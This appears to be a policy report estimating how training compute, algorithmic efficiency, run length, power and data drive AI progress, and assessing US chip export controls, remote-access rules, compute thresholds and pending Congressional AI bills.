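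The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss seems to support the same view. OpenAI tested 13 models on held-out code from its own codebase, and Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it (own calculation). Under the usual loss formula, steady exponential growth in compute reduces the loss by less each year, so the fall should have slowed. No sudden change in the world's chips, electricity or text is known from that month, which suggests that the cause lay inside OpenAI.

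But a backlog may have caused the rapid fall. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, the fall should not last.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. Techkoll also reports that the speed-up at OpenAI could be 4- to 10-fold, depending on how the trend is fitted, and that two broad capability indexes show no matching jump. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that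 raises scores on the indexes but that the loss does not measure.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text.

The biggest gap for checking a forecast is that OpenAI did not publish the training compute behind each point on the chart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart plotted against compute, which would separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods and data.

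It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, forecasters should not expect the pace to keep doubling.

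### The ceiling on training time

Some past sources of growth, such as longer training runs, have a natural limit. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but at some point it is better to start later, with better chips and methods, than to train for longer.

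Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date. A run that lasts *L* years has to start *L* years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If these improve by *g* log units a year, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that each year efficiency triples and hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold, so *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

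Faster progress lowers the ceiling on run length. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months, and the trend would have crossed it in mid-2025 (own calculation). But gw reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. If the largest runs last 3.5 months in late 2026, run length would not reach 8.6 months until mid-2029 (own calculation).

Companies can respond by using more chips, as Epoch AI points out. To make up for the lost growth, the number of chips in the largest runs would have to rise 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold (own calculation from the breakdown since 2018). That would put more pressure on factories and power supplies, which AI companies do not fully control.

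### Factories, power and text

AI companies can pay for a chip factory, but it takes years to build, and its machines come from a few specialised suppliers.

Electricity is a similar problem. The largest AI site drew about 1 gigawatt in November 2026. If computing capacity at the largest site keeps doubling every seven months and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the largest site will need about 13 gigawatts three years later, roughly 16 times the average use of San Diego (own calculation). Developers can reduce the power needed at any one site by spreading a training run over several.

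Human text may run short at about the same time, since a single training run could reach the estimated public stock around 2029.

The table shows how growth since 2018 would have differed if particular inputs had grown more slowly, grown faster or run out. The baseline is 3.65-fold yearly growth in training compute and a tripling of efficiency. "General chip progress" accounts for 49% of the gain in speed per chip, and data accounts for 66% of the gain in efficiency, the same share as in the small experiments by Patel and Han. All results are our own calculations.

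| What changes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.9× | 2.9 |
| General chip progress doubles its pace | 12.9× | 2.7 |
| General chip progress stops | 9.2× | 3.1 |
| Speed per chip stops rising | 7.8× | 3.4 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 7.1× | 3.5 |
| Gains from better data stop | 5.3× | 4.1 |
| Chip speed, run length and data gains all stop | 2.5× | 7.7 |
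| AI doubles efficiency growth in log units | 32.8× | 2.0 |
| AI doubles efficiency growth, but chip speed and run length stop rising | 15.2× | 2.5 |

General chip progress alone moves the forecast date by only two or three months, so a forecast for the next few years can leave it out. Text is worth listing separately, because losing all data gains would delay the date by more than a year. Doubling the growth rate of efficiency would bring the date forward by more than losing both faster chips and longer runs would delay it.

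The last row is probably too optimistic, though. Some new methods help only in larger training runs, so if chips became scarce, efficiency would also improve more slowly. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up research should therefore rerun their models with both a fixed supply of chips and lower efficiency growth.

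## Judging what controls on computing power can reach

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep developers in China from getting the most advanced AI chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, faster chips and more of them accounted for about 36% of the growth in effective compute after 2018. Longer training runs and better methods accounted for the rest, and export controls on chips cannot stop methods from crossing borders.

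If a government completely froze a developer's stock of chips, the developer's effective compute would grow 4.6-fold a year (1.53 × 3) instead of 10.9-fold. A 1,000-fold rise would take 4.5 years instead of 2.9, or 6.3 years if runs also stopped getting longer (own calculations). The real delay would probably be greater, because some new methods help only in large runs. Even so, a complete freeze would slow progress a good deal without stopping it, and actual controls are less complete.

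### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Large groups of AI chips are detectable because they fill whole buildings and 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Chips are excludable because whoever has them can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable because anyone can count them and measure their speed. The supply is concentrated in a few companies that design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits.

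A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, direct computing towards uses it favours, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

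The same paper acknowledges that monitoring chips can expose private or commercial information, that control over computing concentrates power in whoever exercises it, and that a small specialised model can be dangerous without needing many chips. It therefore recommends excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from controls.

The four properties did not all hold when neural networks first succeeded on graphics cards.

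| Property | Gaming cards in 2012 | AI data centres in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | No | Yes for the largest sites, less so for small ones |
| Excludable | Hardly, since shops sold the cards to anyone | Partly, since customers can rent chips from abroad |
| Quantifiable | Yes, but most cards had nothing to do with AI | Yes |
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, though China is building up its own |

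AlexNet's two cards drew about 500 watts, and Krizhevsky ran them in a bedroom. The largest AI site in November 2026 could draw about two million times as much (own calculation). Supply was already concentrated in 2012, when Nvidia and AMD sold nearly all gaming cards and TSMC made the chips for both. This concentration would not have helped a regulator much, because neither Nvidia nor AMD knew which few of its millions of customers were training neural networks.

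Some of today's data centres are hard to find too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because several sites can now work on one training run. In a secret run, each site might have only about 5,000 chips.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to know what the chips are being used for. One proposal is compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a record of every job and inspectors rerun a sample to check it. A site with 10,000 H100s working at 40% of top speed can do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To show that it had not secretly done a run of 10²⁵ operations, the owner would have to account for at least two-thirds of its chip-hours (own calculation). Inspectors would need to rerun the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which does not exist yet.

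### Supercomputers and a games console

Governments have tried to control general-purpose computers before. In the 1990s the United States required licences for exporting fast computers, which it rated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS. The government raised it to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000, 28,000 that August, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year (own calculation).

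Officials raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users, was fast enough to fall under the export rules, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster as powerful as a controlled one.

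The policy could still keep the very fastest machines from some buyers as the limit rose, so the rising limit alone does not show that it failed. But the policy protected only the lead those machines had over ordinary ones, and clusters were reducing that lead.

Japan faced a similar problem in April 2000, when its trade ministry decided that exporting Sony's new PlayStation 2 required a permit because the console's graphics processing might be good enough to guide missiles. Sony had already sold about a million in Japan, and it launched the console in the United States that October. The military concern had some basis. Ten years later, the US Air Force built a supercomputer out of more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s. But a rule strict enough to stop foreign armies from getting consoles would also have stopped millions of children.

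Both cases involved mass-market products with many harmless uses, much like the gaming cards of 2012. They are weaker evidence about AI chips in 2026, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and go mostly to a few large buyers, though the trouble with clusters still applies.

### How US rules define a controlled chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first rules on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that both computed and exchanged data with other chips at very high speeds. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links between chips. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed from the criteria.

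The revised definition uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the score stays the same. Chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled. So are some lower-scoring chips with high performance per square millimetre, which keeps manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling a large chip as several small ones.

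The GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, would score about 51. It would take some 95 of them to reach 4,800 (own calculations).

The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, unless they score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. The rule offered a lighter procedure for such cards, in which the exporter notifies the government first, but Nvidia made a slower version for China that scores just over 4,700. As gaming cards improve, more of them will reach any fixed limit, and officials will again have to choose between restricting gamers and raising the limit.

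In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to some high-bandwidth memory and to more of the equipment for making advanced chips.

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for chips scoring under 21,000 with memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is one of them. Officials now consider each application separately, and a few conditions apply:

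- shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers
- an independent US laboratory has to test samples before export
- the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant has to list remote users from China and several other countries.

The score above which exporters have little chance of a licence to sell to China has therefore risen 4.4-fold in a little over two years, faster than the computer limits rose in the 1990s (own calculation). The 1990s limits rose because ordinary computers had caught up with them, whereas the stated reason for the 2026 change is that it serves American leadership in AI. Exporters also still need a licence under the 2026 rule.

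### Chips for rent

A developer can use a chip that is in another country. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent controlled chips in a third country, which US officials came to regard as a loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

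The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Most exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because officials fear the chips will then be shipped elsewhere.

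The limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, these could do 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a third of the compute used for Apertus. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years (own calculations). A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research and modest models, but it cannot rent nearly enough at any single site to train a leading one.

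Counting linked sites together is a sensible answer to the problem that made the computer controls of the 1990s fail. It works only if someone checks how the sites are connected and who the customers really are. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes a possible exemption for commercial recommendation systems. An inspector would need a way to distinguish those systems from other AI work.

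Enforcement has been the weakest part of the controls. Some controlled chips have reached China through companies in other countries. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted this to Congress in December but said the company had not known. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip-making company", according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). The remark was partly for political effect, but it fits the company's history. Nvidia built its business selling to customers it didn't know, and for most of that time it had no reason to ask what they wanted the chips for.

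Just before the hearings, Nvidia promised to make companies that rent out its advanced chips verify the identity and location of their users, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026).

### How much delay a chip control buys

Nvidia's H20 for China gave buyers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. If effective compute otherwise grows 10.9-fold a year, a threefold loss causes a delay of ln 3 / ln 10.9 years, or about five and a half months. A tenfold loss causes a delay of about a year. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume that everything else keeps growing at the same rate. A company could avoid the shorter delay by spending three times as much, if it could find enough chips and electricity.

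In a November letter that EconoTimes describes, US senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. That gap is close to the calculated delay, but we can infer little from it about whether the controls work. Chinese developers also differ in funding and experience, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

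Some rules apply to models rather than chips, and which models they cover depends on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Suppose also that each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing and algorithms become three times as efficient. The cost of matching the model then falls by a factor of 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 each year.

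| Years later | Compute needed to match the model | Cost of matching it | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $26 million | $77 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $6.6 million | $59 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | $46 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | $110,000 | $27 million |

All the figures are this report's own calculations. After one year, a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer covers new models with the same ability. Even the EU's lower threshold would stop covering them after a little over two years. Over time, a training run of 10²⁶ operations also gets cheaper and produces a much more capable model, so the rule covers more developers.

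The threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same ability, but rise four- or fivefold every year to cover only the largest training runs. Legislators have to choose between these goals because no single number can meet both for long.

General chip progress does little to weaken controls on computing power. Better hardware accounts for 19% of the fall in cost on a log scale, and algorithms for 81%. The cost falls 100-fold in 3.4 years. Without hardware improvement, the same fall would take 4.2 years, about ten months longer (own calculations).

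The 1.3-fold rate is slightly slower than the trend Sastry and colleagues cite, a doubling every two to two and a half years. The threefold rate for efficiency is much less certain. With the 1.3-fold rate unchanged, a 100-fold fall in cost would take 4.8 years if efficiency improved twofold a year, and 1.8 years if it improved tenfold. The cost may also fall more slowly for small training runs, or faster for developers who train on a larger model's answers.

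### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who wrote the essay on the hardware lottery, was at the AI company Cohere when she published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data and training after the main run can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one. A model can also improve by using more compute when it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not count. Hooker prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

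Later developments have mostly supported these points. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Heim was also a main author on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent endorsements. Heim and Koessler regard training compute as a first filter for picking out models that need closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, others can check the figure, and a university group with a small budget never comes near the threshold. A test of dangerous abilities is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody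 can run it before the model exists.

Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than their titles suggest. Whether a compute threshold is reasonable depends largely on what happens to a developer who exceeds it. If the law requires only a report and some testing, wrongly including a harmless model does little harm, and Heim and Koessler's filter makes sense. If the law forbids the training run, mistakes do much more harm, and Hooker's objections are much stronger.

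Neither answer helps with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A threshold that officials update every year or so seems worth having for the newest and largest models, but it is close to useless for abilities that were new three years ago, as the table shows. For those abilities, governments would need to test models directly or prepare for the abilities to become widespread.

Chip controls can limit how a model is used after training, which a training threshold does not cover. Letting a model compute for longer, or serving it to millions of people, takes a lot of chips, even if training it did not.

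### Text, software and published models

Chip rules do not affect web text that developers have already copied, though copyright law and crawler blocking may limit what they collect in the future. Chip rules do not cover free software either. US export law generally does not restrict published software, so anyone in China can download PyTorch.

The United States briefly tried to control models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but only those whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

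China is now proposing similar controls on its own exports. A draft of 16 October 2026 would cover 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports.

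Both governments thus exempted published material, partly because controlling it would be futile, as the RSA case suggests, and partly because they benefit from its publication. Chinese laboratories, for example, have won users around the world by giving models away. But the exemption gives developers some influence over what the rules cover, because publishing a model puts it beyond the reach of most later controls.

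### Acting early or late

The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described a general dilemma in 1980. A new technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change.

A regulator who wanted to slow neural network research in 2012 would have had to restrict gaming cards, or the factories and memory used to make them. That would have harmed gamers, film studios and scientists. Researchers could have used tuned CPUs instead, with a delay of perhaps one to eight years. The rule would also have been hard to justify, because the best-known result of the research was a program that recognised objects in photographs.

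General chip progress is also a poor target today. Stopping it entirely would delay AI by only two or three months over the next few years, while everyone who buys a phone or computer would get a worse one than they otherwise would.

Equipment made for AI is a better target for controls. Data centres now bring in more than 90% of Nvidia's revenue, so a rule on its data-centre chips falls mostly on AI developers, and a handful of companies buy most of the chips. This differs from Collingridge's pattern in one way, because the equipment AI runs on has become easier to control over time.

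Because controls came late, methods, text and software have already spread, and no chip rule can reverse that. Late controls can still affect who trains the next generation of large models, but they have much less effect on who can reproduce the last one. Controls on chipmaking equipment are an intermediate case, since they affect AI chips through factories that also supply phones and cars.

### The bills before Congress

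In the United States, attention has been moving from chips to models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
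| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for unintended actions of models that affect others |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the subject of this report. It would let the regulator set limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could presumably include compute and perhaps data, no matter which industry first paid for them. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated research.

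That would reach algorithmic efficiency, the largest source of growth, which chip controls miss. It would also be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors have no way to count ideas as they count machines. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the rates in the example above, the cost of matching a given model would fall almost eightfold in that time (own calculation).
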